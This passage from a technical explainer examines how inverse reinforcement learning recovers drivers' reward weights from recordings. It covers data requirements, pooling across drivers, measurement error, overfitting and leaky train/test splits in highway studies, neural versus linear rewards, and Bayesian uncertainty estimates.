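If the candidates are the original three drivers, the robust choice is to change lane now, with a loss of at most 0.10. If a researcher excludes the risk-seeker as implausible and includes the very cautious driver, the robust choice is to wait, with a loss of at most 0.21. The recordings are identical in both cases. Since the line of indistinguishable weights continues indefinitely in both directions, the researcher has to set limits on it before the worst case is meaningful. Lazzati and Metelli set limits by restricting every reward to values between 0 and 1. For a driver, the limits would have to come from a judgement about how much risk a person could plausibly enjoy or fear.

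## Collecting enough driving, and the right driving

If the recorded scenes leave no flat direction in the likelihood, more data will bring the estimated weights closer to the ones that best fit the driver. The amount of data needed depends on how much information each choice gives about the weights, and hours of recording are a poor measure of that.

### How many choices one weight takes

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between a faster and a slower option. The researcher knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on lost speed, whose true value is −2. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in lost speed between the options and $p$ the probability that the driver takes the better one. The curvature per choice is $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, so the earlier formula for the standard error after $M$ independent choices becomes

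$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\Delta\sqrt{M\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \approx \frac{1}{\text{SE}^2\,\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

If the options differ only in lost speed, by 0.5, the reward gap is 1 and $p$ is 0.73. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 then requires $1/(0.04 \times 0.25 \times 0.197)$, or about 500 choices. If the difference is only 0.05, the gap is 0.1, $p$ is 0.525, and the same precision requires about 40,000 choices.

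In 500 choices of the first kind, the driver takes the faster option about 366 times, give or take 10, and 10 more would move the estimate from −2 to −2.2. In the second kind, the weight barely affects the driver's choices. The driver takes the faster option about 21,000 times out of 40,000, and the researcher has to measure that share to within a quarter of a percentage point.

The options may also differ in risk, whose weight in the reward the researcher already knows. This difference in risk changes the reward gap between the options without changing the difference in lost speed.

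| Difference in lost speed | Reward gap | Probability of the better option | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, and the faster option is riskier, so the two are equally good | 0 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 500 |
| 0.5, and the slower option is also much riskier | 5 | 0.993 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 40,000 |

Scenes are most useful when the options differ a lot in the feature and the driver could still choose either one. An evening on an empty motorway contains few such scenes. With several unknown weights, the scenes must also offer different trade-offs, like the larger gap in the earlier example. A researcher who replaces small-difference scenes with large-difference ones needs one eightieth of the choices, so the variety of situations matters more than the number of choices. Where an experimenter can set the driving conditions, choosing them actively can also reduce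 the data needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports needing up to five times fewer demonstrations that way.

### From one weight to many

The same calculation extends to any number of weights. Let $\hat w$ be the weights estimated from $n$ independent drives, $w^*$ the best-fitting weights, $C$ the curvature matrix per drive, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the feature totals across the driver's actual drives. For large $n$ and $\beta = 1$,

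$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat w - w^*)^\top C\,(\hat w - w^*)\right] \approx \frac{d_*}{n}, \qquad d_* = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\, C^{-1}).$$

The number $d_*$ is the effective dimension. If the choice model is right and the state and action determine the next state, $\Sigma$ equals $C$ and $d_*$ is the number of weights. For a single weight, this formula gives the 500 and the 40,000.

Statisticians have long known that this result holds in the limit, as the number of drives goes to infinity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a bound of the same form, up to constants and logarithmic factors, holds with high probability once the number of drives passes a finite threshold. This threshold rises as the smallest curvature falls. The paper also proves that no method can beat the $1/n$ rate when the model is right and the dynamics are deterministic.

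The second bound concerns prediction. The average log-likelihood of a new drive falls short of what the best weights would achieve by about $d_*/(2n)$. In earlier guarantees for IRL, this kind of shortfall shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it took four times as many drives. Under the new bound, it takes only twice as many. When $d_*$ equals the number of weights, the smallest curvature affects only the threshold, because errors in directions with little curvature hardly change predictions in the same situations.

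These results assume a linear reward with known features, independent drives, some curvature in every direction, and the ability to compute the best policy for any weights. If the features are wrong, $\hat w$ still converges, but to the best-fitting weights among those allowed, which may not be the driver's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments and leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

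### Hours and independent choices

Logging a car ten times a second while it follows another for thirty seconds produces 300 rows of data. The driver may have made only one decision in that time, which was how large a gap to keep. If so, treating the rows as 300 separate choices would make the standard errors about seventeen times too small.

The effective dimension shows how much repeated choices are worth. Suppose each recording contains $m$ similar choices, and the choices within a recording have correlation $\rho$ because the driver is in the same mood behind the same lorry. If the model treats them as independent, the curvature per recording is $m$ times that of one choice. The actual variance of the feature totals is larger than that by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, and so

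$$d_* = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten choices and a correlation of 0.5, $d_*$ is 5.5, so the ten choices carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as one choice. A researcher who wants 500 independent choices should therefore collect separate trips on different days with different traffic before asking anyone to drive for longer.

### The worst case

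A second line of theory gives much larger numbers. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to be any table of values between −1 and 1, one for each state, action and time step. Their aim is to estimate the whole set of rewards under which the driver's behaviour is optimal. An estimated set is accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in either set has a neighbour in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ time steps and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, any method that achieves this reliably needs, in the hardest problem of that size, a number of queries of at least the order of

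$$\frac{T^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

If the dynamics don't change over time, $T^3$ becomes $T^2$. In the paper's setting, a simple sampling strategy matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. With its constants, even a toy road with 1,000 states, five actions, fifty steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.03$ requires about 490 million queries, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples that.

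The 490 million figure counts queries, not recorded drives. In a query, the learner picks any state and action, then sees what happens next and what the expert would do in the chosen state. In the main version of the theorem, the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all the queries go into learning the dynamics. An engineer with a good physical model of the car already knows some of those dynamics. But nobody can place a real driver in any state they like. Some states never appear in a fixed set of recordings, and according to the overview in *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the learner can then recover only a smaller set inside the set of compatible rewards and a larger set around it.

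The contrast between the two theories comes mostly from how many unknowns each involves. A researcher who commits to six features has to find six numbers, while the toy road's reward table has 250,000 entries.

### What driving studies collected

Driving studies range in size from 80 recorded drives to more than 100 million trips. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) fits a separate reward to each driver for following another car at motorway speeds. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner built for the self-driving company Motional and run on the Las Vegas Strip. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) covers learning which routes people prefer. *Q-based Variational Inverse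 Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate, and tests it on tasks including a simulated highway.

| Study | Driving used for fitting | Reward | Whose preferences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuderer and colleagues (2015) | Real highway driving by two people | Weights on chosen features | Each person's | Different average acceleration and jerk for the two |
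| Wu and colleagues (2020) | 80 free drives; 150 merging pairs | 4 weights; 6 weights | An average over drivers | Errors of 0.21 m and 0.066 m |
| Sheng and colleagues | 42 drivers with 11 to 60 events each, every event at least 30 s long | 25 weights per driver | Each person's, then four groups' | Correct group for 6 of 7 further drivers |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | About 109,000 scenes of 11 s, from a set of 182,032 (556 hours) | Neural network, about 88,700 parameters | Skilled drivers, pooled | 6.9 of 8.5 road miles without a takeover |
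| Barnes and colleagues | 110 million trips | Up to 360 million parameters | A population's, by region | Exact route matches up from 43% to 50% |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Demonstrations in a highway simulator | Distribution over rewards | The simulator expert's | A range of plausible rewards and a policy |

Only Kuderer et al. and Sheng et al. tried to recover what particular people want, and both had little data on each person. According to Sheng et al., Kuderer et al.'s method produced distinct driving for two users. This shows that the method can distinguish between two people, but two people are too few to show how reliably it does so.

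Sheng and colleagues started with 98 instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and treated each car as one driver. Of the 85 drivers with usable car-following events, they excluded the 36 who had ten or fewer. They divided speed and distance into five ranges each and gave each of the 25 combinations its own weight. One data point covers three seconds, so a driver with eleven events of the minimum length provides 110 points, or about four per weight, and the points are far from independent.

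A large weight on low speed and short distance may only mean that somebody commutes in heavy traffic, not that they prefer to drive this way. Sheng and colleagues observe that one of their four groups drives the way people usually do in heavy traffic. Recordings of the same person on an open road would help with this problem, but longer recordings of the same commute wouldn't correct it.

Phan-Minh and colleagues had thousands of times more driving data than Wu and colleagues, but most of it was uneventful. About 90% of the scenes were on straight road, and the car was stopped in 29% (some scenes were both). They also removed every lane change because their aim was good adaptive cruise control. Their 556 hours therefore don't show when a driver would rather overtake than follow, the choice that determines the weight on lost speed in the earlier example.

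### One driver's reward or everybody's

Pooling drivers gives more data for estimating each weight, but the result describes an average driver. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how much drivers differ. Suppose their weights on lost speed vary around an average of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researcher knows that average. Using it for every driver gives a typical error of 0.5. With the options from the first example, 50 choices by one driver give a standard error of 0.64, so the average is the better guess for that driver. The personal estimate becomes more accurate than the average at about 80 choices.

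A hierarchical model uses both. It treats each driver's weight as a draw from the population and pulls the personal estimate towards the average, more strongly when the driver has supplied less data. After 50 choices, the driver's own estimate gets a share of

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.64^2} \approx 0.38.$$

A personal estimate of −3 becomes −2.38, and the typical error falls to 0.39, lower than with either method alone. After 500 choices the share is 0.86, and the population has little effect on the estimate. The gain depends on the driver resembling the others. For a driver far from the average, such as a very anxious one, the model moves the estimate in the wrong direction until it has data on enough of that driver's choices.

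Sheng and colleagues share data differently, by sorting the 42 drivers' rewards into four groups. They assign a new driver with up to ten events the average reward of the group with the most similar speeds and distances. They tested this on seven drivers with more than 60 events each, using ten of each driver's events for the assignment and fitting a reward directly to the rest. With six, eight or nine events, the two methods agreed on the group for six of the seven drivers, which is the reported accuracy of 85.7%. With fewer than six events, they agreed for at most four drivers. Each driver changes the accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the reported figure is the best of ten attempts, so it probably overstates how well the method works. The direct fit used as the truth is also an IRL estimate, with the same features and the same problem separating drivers' preferences from the effects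 of traffic.

Barnes and colleagues pool driving data by region and train a separate reward for each one. They find that a region's reward does worse elsewhere, which suggests that preferences vary by region, though differences in maps and traffic could contribute. They name a hierarchical model of individuals as a possible next step. The Bayesian method of Bajgar and colleagues could serve a similar purpose, since other people's driving could supply its prior distribution over rewards. Huang, Lv and Wu fit both personal and general rewards to highway drivers, so the two can be compared directly on new drives.

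Less obviously, plain pooling treats disagreement between drivers as if it were inconsistency within one driver. Suppose half the drivers have a weight of −4 on lost speed and the other half don't care about it. When the options differ by 0.5, the first half take the faster one 88% of the time and the second half 50%, which makes 69% overall. The single weight that reproduces 69% is −1.6, which matches neither group nor their average of −2. More drives from the same mixture would only make the estimate of −1.6 more precise.

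The accuracy of an estimate of a population's reward also depends on the number of drivers. If a reward weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 across drivers, its average over five drivers has a standard error of 0.22, even with unlimited recordings of each.

### Errors in the recordings

Many features depend on acceleration or jerk, which researchers often compute from positions. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the interval between positions is $h$, the error in the computed acceleration has standard deviation $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/h^2$. If $\sigma$ is one centimetre and positions are recorded ten times a second, this is 2.4 m/s², about what Phan-Minh and colleagues call firm braking. Researchers smooth the positions first to reduce this error, but heavy smoothing also removes real jolts, which makes a jerky driver appear to value comfort.

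Random errors in a feature also pull its weight towards zero. To a first approximation, the weight shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\text{(true difference)}^2}{\text{(true difference)}^2 + \text{(measurement error)}^2}$$

where both are typical sizes. An error of 0.05 in the measured difference in lost speed costs about 1% when the options differ by 0.5. When they differ by 0.05, it halves the weight, and the 40,000 choices would then give a precise estimate of −1.

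During fitting, Phan-Minh and colleagues replaced each recorded drive with the most similar of their generated candidates. When they used the recorded drive itself, the planner's comfort score in simulation dropped from 0.84 to 0.55. They explain that recorded drives don't come from the same distribution as the candidates. A real drive has small irregularities that no smooth candidate has, so the network can learn to recognise recordings without learning what makes them good.

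Errors in the map can also end up in the reward. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with poor GPS quality, but their map wrongly marked a street in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is never closed. Their largest model, which has a separate parameter for every road segment, learned a large positive reward for the gated segment that cancelled the mistake. This improves the routes, but the large reward doesn't mean that drivers prefer that street. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of what they learn doesn't reflect what users want, despite considerable effort to clean the data.

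### The missing near-misses

Near-misses, like crashes, are rare in recordings of good drivers. In the test scenes of Phan-Minh and colleagues, the human experts scored zero for both collisions and tailgating. Suppose a driver has 10,000 opportunities to take a dangerous gap and never does. With 95% confidence, the probability of taking the gap is below 3 in 10,000, so the reward for taking it is at least 8 units lower than the reward for the alternative. The data place no upper limit on this difference. A difference of 12 fits almost as well as a difference of 80, but a planner weighing a small risk of collision against a long delay would act very differently under the two.

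One remedy is to look for scenes that begin with a difficult situation, such as another car cutting in. The selection has to depend on how the scene starts. If a researcher picks scenes because the driver ended up dangerously close, the sample exaggerates how often drivers let that happen, and the method underestimates their dislike of risk.

Phan-Minh and colleagues created difficult starts by randomly shifting the car's initial position, typically by about a metre. Without the shifts, the tailgating score in simulation rose from 0.015 to 0.055. They also gave more weight to scenes the model predicted badly, multiplying each scene's loss by $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the model's probability for the demonstrated drive. A scene with $P = 0.1$ gets 81 times the weight of one with $P = 0.9$. Without this weighting, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.004, although with 1,000 simulated scenes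 the difference may amount to three collisions. A hand-written filter removes unsafe candidates before the planner chooses.

These methods are sensible if the goal is a safe car, but little of the caution they produce is evidence about what the expert drivers wanted. No human drove the recoveries from the shifted positions, the extra weighting means the model's average features no longer match the driver's, and the filter reflects the engineers' view of safety.

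### Does IRL need little data?

Accounts of IRL disagree on how much data it needs. Hu and colleagues list its high demand for data among its main problems, while Phan-Minh and colleagues note that early work on driving in a parking lot learned several styles from a handful of demonstrations. That work used a static environment and a few carefully chosen features. Wu and colleagues' 80 drives were also enough to learn four weights, but not to learn their neural reward.

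With four weights and 80 drives, the formula $d_*/(2n)$ gives an expected shortfall of 0.025 in the log-likelihood of a new drive. A linear reward with 88,700 weights would need about 1.8 million drives to do as well. That figure is only a rough guide for a neural network, which isn't linear and whose training may leave much of its flexibility unused, but it suggests why Motional needed a fleet's worth of recordings.

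More expressive rewards can predict routes better when there is enough data. In nine test cities, Barnes and colleagues' hand-tuned routing rule matched 42.7% of trips exactly, a learned linear reward matched 45.5%, and their largest model matched 50.3%. They didn't vary the number of trips, so the comparison doesn't show how well the largest model would do with fewer.

Even for a single hand-chosen feature, how much driving is enough depends on what the reward will be used for. With 500 choices between options that differ by only 0.05 in lost speed, the estimated share of faster choices might be 52.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to predict more choices of the same kind. But the estimated weight on lost speed is then −2, with a standard error of 1.8. For options that differ by 0.5, weights within one standard error of that estimate predict a share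 of faster choices between 52% and 87%.

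## Testing for overfitting

A reward function overfits when its weights reflect chance features of the recorded drives. It then predicts those drives well but new drives clearly worse. Even a reward function with only two weights can overfit, as can a network with millions of parameters.

### A fit with no best answer

Suppose the only recording of the driver behind the slow car shows a lane change. Changing lane loses the least speed of the three options, so a more negative weight on lost speed always makes the lane change more probable. The closeness weight is fixed at −1 throughout the table. The last column gives the average log-likelihood of further choices by a driver whose true weights are (−2, −1), and who therefore changes lane only 53% of the time.

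| Weight on lost speed | Probability of the recorded lane change | Log-likelihood of the recording | Average log-likelihood of new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.53 | −0.63 | −1.01 |
| −5 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −1.35 |
| −10 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −2.58 |
| −20 | 0.9999 | −0.00006 | −5.30 |

The log-likelihood of the recording rises towards zero without reaching it, so no finite weight fits best. Meanwhile, predictions of new choices get worse. A reward with a weight of −5 already predicts them less well than giving all three options equal probability, which would score −1.10. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps will still return a finite weight, and its output won't show that the weight would have kept growing.

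The same thing happens with more data if some direction $v$ in the space of weights makes every recorded drive score at least as high as all its alternatives, and higher than at least one of them. Extra features make such a direction more likely to exist. A driver who tosses a coin between two options in every scene has no preferences. Yet by a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, seven weights have a 50% chance of fitting 14 such choices perfectly, barring coincidences among the features. With 12 choices the probability is 73%, and with 35 it is about one in 10,000.

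### What a penalty repairs, and what it costs

The usual repair is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood and maximise

$$\sum_i \log p(\xi_i \mid w) - \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

As the weights grow, the penalty eventually outweighs any gain in likelihood, so the estimated weights are always finite. The penalty has the same effect as a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(2\lambda)$. The results for the single lane change are as follows.

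| $\lambda$ | Standard deviation of the prior | Fitted weights (lost speed, closeness) | Probability of the lane change | Average log-likelihood of new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | (−3.40, 2.04) | 0.88 | −1.39 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | (−1.24, 0.74) | 0.58 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 0.7 | (−0.19, 0.11) | 0.37 | −1.07 |

A strong penalty makes the driver look almost indifferent to everything, while a weak one leaves most of the overfitting in place. All three fits give closeness a positive weight, although this driver dislikes it. As the earlier analysis showed, the three options can't separate the two weights, so the penalty alone determines how the preference is divided between them. A squared penalty favours two moderate weights over one large one, so the fit wrongly attributes a taste for risk to the driver.

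Choosing $\lambda$ requires a second set of drives, because weakening the penalty never worsens the fit to the drives used to fit the reward function. An unbiased estimate of the error requires a third set, used neither for fitting nor for choosing $\lambda$.

### Personal and shared rewards on a Los Angeles highway

The most detailed test of overfitting for individual drivers comes from the highway study introduced earlier (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020). Huang, Wu and Lv revised it in 2021 under a new title, *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the figures below come from that revision. They used the NGSIM dataset, which holds the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles on 640 metres of US Highway 101, recorded ten times a second from 7:50 to 8:05 one morning. They picked 100 vehicles at random, 50 that changed lane and 50 that didn't.

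The reward has eight features: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk, closeness to the car in front and to the car behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver's manoeuvre forces on others. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 and learned the other seven weights with a squared penalty on their size ($\lambda = 0.01$). For each five-second scene, the sampler generates about 30 candidate trajectories by combining target speeds spaced 1 m/s apart with three lane choices (stay, move left or move right).

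A personal reward was fitted to each driver, and one shared reward was fitted to 150 drives by 20 vehicles. The error is the distance, after five seconds, between the car's recorded position and the nearest of the three candidate trajectories that the reward makes most probable. For scale, candidates with neighbouring target speeds end 2.5 metres apart.

| Model | Error on test scenes (m) |
|---|---|
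| Personal reward | 2.066 |
| Shared reward | 2.681 |
| Rule-based car-following and lane-changing | 4.504 |
| Constant speed | 4.986 |

The comparison with the rule-based and constant-speed models in the bottom two rows is uneven. Each learned reward is scored on the best of three predictions, while those models make only one, which must account for some of the two-metre gap. The comparison between personal and shared rewards is fairer because both are scored on the best of three.

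Huang and colleagues tested for overfitting by comparing these errors with the errors on the training scenes, for both the full method and a version in which the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the driver does.

| Reward | Surrounding cars | Training error (m) | Test error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | React | 1.572 | 2.066 |
| Personal | Don't react | 1.533 | 2.145 |
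| Shared | React | 2.231 | 2.681 |
| Shared | Don't react | 2.161 | 3.174 |

Performance with personal rewards declines by 31% on test scenes, which shows some overfitting, although Huang and colleagues call the decline on test scenes slight. The personal reward still has the lowest test error. The error rises by 40% when surrounding cars don't react.

### Why unresponsive traffic fits better and predicts worse

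The recorded paths of the other cars already contain their responses to what the driver actually did. For example, if the driver stayed in lane, the car in the next lane kept its speed. The sampler may then generate a candidate in which the driver changes lanes into the space ahead of that car. In reality the other driver would brake a little, but in the version without reactions the car keeps its recorded speed, and the candidate ends in a crash or near-crash.

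In the three-option example, the driver stays behind with probability 0.27. If the simulated traffic doesn't respond and the lane change ends in a collision with a penalty of 10, the lane change contributes almost nothing to the sum. The probability of staying, the recorded choice, then rises to 0.57 with the same weights. The fit improves because the simulator has effectively removed an alternative, and the weights are then fitted to a choice the driver never faced. Huang and colleagues suggest the same cause, a biased estimate of the partition function.

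A wrong model of the traffic can cause this kind of overfitting, raising the training score and lowering the test score. Having too many parameters isn't the cause, since both versions learn the same seven weights.

Unresponsive traffic adds 0.08 metres to the test error of personal rewards but 0.49 metres to that of the shared reward. This may be because a personal reward's test scenes come from the same minute of traffic as its training scenes, so errors in the reward that improve its fit to the training scenes also improve its fit to the test scenes.

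### What the random split shares

Each vehicle spent 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's record into 50 five-second scenes and randomly assigned 35 to the training set and 15 to the test set. Fifty separate scenes would take 250 seconds, so the scenes must overlap. If a record lasts 60 seconds and the scenes are evenly spaced, a new scene starts about every 1.1 seconds and shares about 3.9 of its five seconds with the next.

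A test scene from the middle of the record has an immediate neighbour in the training set with probability 0.92. It overlaps eight scenes in all, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is less than one in 100,000. Almost every test scene therefore repeats driving from the training set, shifted by a second or so. A reward could pass this test even if it captured only how one person drove behind one particular car for one minute.

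The overlap also means that the 35 training scenes contain at most about 12 separate ones. That is few for fitting seven weights, as the coin-tossing driver shows, although a scene with 30 candidates provides more information than a choice between two. Recordings of drivers who never change lane barely limit the estimate of how much they dislike sideways acceleration, so the penalty probably largely determines that weight.

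Personal rewards benefit from the overlap more than the shared reward does. At most 20 of the 100 test vehicles can have contributed to the shared reward, so it was learned without data from at least 80 of the drivers. The 0.6-metre advantage of personal rewards therefore comes from fitting both the driver's preferences and that minute's driving. Huang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but a significance test can't separate these two effects.

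In the study's main test, the planner uses the recorded future paths of the surrounding cars, which would not be available on the road. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced those recordings with a forecast. The error of the personal rewards rose from 2.066 to 2.316 metres, while that of the shared reward rose only from 2.681 to 2.722. This reduced the advantage of personal rewards by a third, to 0.41 metres.

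### Stricter splits

A researcher should divide the recordings into training and test sets before cutting them into scenes, so that the sets don't overlap. Which data to hold out depends on the claim being tested.

The smallest improvement is to hold out a later block of time. With a 60-second record, one could fit on the first 40 seconds, discard the next five and test on the last 15. That leaves only three separate test scenes per driver, which is too few to judge anyone individually. Across 100 drivers it gives 300 scenes, enough to compare personal with shared rewards. Huang and colleagues have published their code in the repository *Driving IRL NGSIM*, so others could rerun the study this way. The test would still favour a reward fitted to that morning's traffic, because the driver may be following the same car in both blocks.

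Testing on unseen trips removes that advantage. If a weight fitted to a driver's Monday commute also helps predict their Sunday drive, it is more likely to reflect that driver's preferences. NGSIM can't be used for this test because it records each car over a single short stretch of road. Instrumented cars, like those in Sheng and colleagues' study, can record repeated trips by the same driver.

The natural test of a shared reward is on unseen drivers, with all the scenes from one person kept on the same side of the split. A purely personal reward can't be tested this way, but a method that assigns new drivers to groups, or pulls their rewards towards a population average, can. Claims about other places need tests on unseen roads. All the data in Huang and colleagues' study come from the same 640 metres of road, whereas Wu and colleagues also tested on a second layout.

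In all these tests, the uncertainty of the result depends on the number of held-out units. Averaging over 15 scenes from each of four unseen drivers still tests the reward on only four people. It also helps to repeat the fit with a quarter, half and all of the training drives. If test error is still falling when all the drives are used, more driving data should reduce it further. If training and test error have met at a high level, the features or the model of how drivers choose are more likely at fault, and the reward may fail even on the training scenes.

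### Linear and neural rewards

A linear reward can overfit, but it can also be too rigid. Suppose a driver minds a short gap at 120 km/h but hardly notices it at 20 km/h. A single weight on closeness can't represent this. An engineer who anticipates the problem can add the product of speed and closeness as a feature. A neural network can learn such combinations without an engineer specifying them, but it can just as easily learn combinations that occurred by chance in the training drives.

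Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to fit a network with the maximum entropy model. If $r(s)$ is the network's reward for state $s$ and $\theta$ its parameters, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \left(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\right)\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ counts the visits to $s$ in the demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the count the current reward predicts. The first factor tells the network which states should earn more, and ordinary backpropagation supplies the second. With a single linear output, the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected features. Wulfmeier and colleagues also penalise the network's parameters and interpret the penalty as a prior.

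The method was tested on small artificial maps with a known reward, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It was evaluated on both the training maps and new ones. It matched the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and beat them on one where the reward depended on complicated interactions between features. This is good evidence that a network helps when such interactions exist, but it can't show how common they are in people's driving.

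In *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, You, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a simulated highway with 960 states and five actions. Their expert was a program that maximised a hand-written reward, with one version for overtaking and another for tailgating. They recorded 500 demonstrations of 1,500 steps in each style and fitted a network with about 1,200 parameters. Two of their three algorithms recovered at least 99% of the expert's policy. The third, which used the full-length demonstrations, didn't converge.

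The 99% figure is little help in judging overfitting. The demonstrations contain 750,000 steps, an average of nearly 800 per state, so few situations would have been new to the network. The hand-written reward was also a weighted sum of features, which a linear fit with the right features could have represented exactly, but You and colleagues compare only versions of their own neural method. Their result shows that a network can work well without being given the features when data are plentiful.

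*Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches and uses human demonstrations in real traffic. Its reward is still a weighted sum, but a network sets new weights for every planning cycle based on the features and actions of all the candidates from the previous cycle. Keeping to the lane centre can then count for more on a straight road than in a bend. The paper compares this method with two alternatives that use linear rewards. One learns several rewards and estimates which of them currently applies, and the other is given the type of situation in advance.

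The network did better than the first alternative and about as well as the second. Its flexibility made up for the missing information about the situation but gave no further benefit. If an engineer can name the relevant situations and recognise them reliably, separate linear rewards would seem to be enough, with far fewer parameters.

Weights that depend on the situation can also overfit. A network flexible enough to distinguish every training scene could give each one its own weights, and each scene would then have the same problem as the single lane change. Weights that jump from one cycle to the next can also make the car's behaviour erratic. *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (Rosbach, 2024) describes a later version whose network uses earlier cycles to keep the driving consistent.

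These and the earlier results suggest that the amount of driving data should determine how flexible a reward to fit. A neural reward did far worse than a linear one on Wu and colleagues' 80 drives, while the largest model beat the linear one on the 110 million trips of the Google Maps study. The data available for learning one driver's reward is nearly always closer in size to Wu and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues chose a linear reward because they feared that a network would generalise less well and be harder to interpret, though they name a neural reward as future work.

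### Reporting a range of rewards

A penalised fit returns one set of weights, with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. Bayesian IRL keeps them all and attaches a probability to each. It combines the prior $p(w)$ with the likelihood of the recorded drives $D$ to give the posterior

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

For the single lane change and the prior with standard deviation 2.2, the penalised fit gave weights of −1.24 for lost speed and 0.74 for closeness. The posterior has similar means, −1.3 and 0.8, but standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.1, so the apparent taste for risk is well within the noise. Even a million recordings of the same three options would reduce the standard deviation of the closeness weight only to about 1.9, because the data never separate it from the weight on lost speed. A posterior therefore includes uncertainty that more driving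 would not remove, as well as uncertainty that it would.

The difficulty is computational. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007 with a method that draws thousands of reward functions from the posterior, and each new one requires solving the planning problem again. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 method by working backwards. They represent uncertainty about the expected totals $Q(s,a)$, assuming that the driver acts optimally after the first action. Given these totals, the reward for a single step follows by subtraction,

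$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each $Q$, together with the correlations between them. Training rewards it for making the demonstrated actions probable and penalises it for moving the implied distribution of rewards away from the prior.

Uncertainty estimates need a separate test of whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. On 100 small artificial maps with five short demonstrations each, Bajgar and colleagues' intervals contained the true reward in 90% of the states. Intervals from an earlier fast method, published in 2021, contained it in 52%, so they were far too narrow.

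In the highway simulator, they also measured the probability each method assigned to expert actions it hadn't been trained on. Their method did well after a single demonstration, while the others overfitted at first and caught up when given more data. With three demonstrations, all the methods produced driving about as good as the expert's. The advantage is therefore greatest when there is little data, as is usually the case for an individual driver.

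Bajgar and colleagues also used the posterior to plan cautiously, by choosing the policy with the best average score over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, this changed the worst-case score from 49.0 to 49.7, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. With a slower sampling method, which the study uses as its benchmark for the true posterior, cautious planning reached a worst-case score of 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between 49.7 and 62.1 as a sign that their approximation is less accurate for the extremes of the posterior than for its average.

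None of these experiments used human drivers. On the artificial maps, the expert chose actions by the same rule that the method assumes, with a known level of noise, so the 90% coverage confirms that the approximation works when the model is right. With recorded driving, the posterior would be too narrow if the method counted overlapping scenes as separate evidence, missed a feature or modeled the traffic wrongly. A human driver's true weights aren't available, but a researcher can check predictions of the driver's later choices. If a method gives 90% intervals for how often someone will overtake on unseen trips, the researcher can count how many contain the actual frequency.

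## Running the learned driver to test the assumptions

A reward function can make recorded drives highly probable and still produce driving unlike the driver's. One reason is that people choose noisily, while a planner usually picks the option with the highest reward. The driver behind the slow car changes lane in 53% of cases, but a planner that maximises the same reward always changes lane, even if the fitted weights are exactly right. Another reason is that the likelihood only covers situations the driver got into. A planner's own choices can lead it into other situations, where the reward may be badly wrong.

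Both problems show up when a researcher runs the learned driver in simulation, and the mistakes it makes can point to the faulty assumption.

### Learned drivers on German motorways

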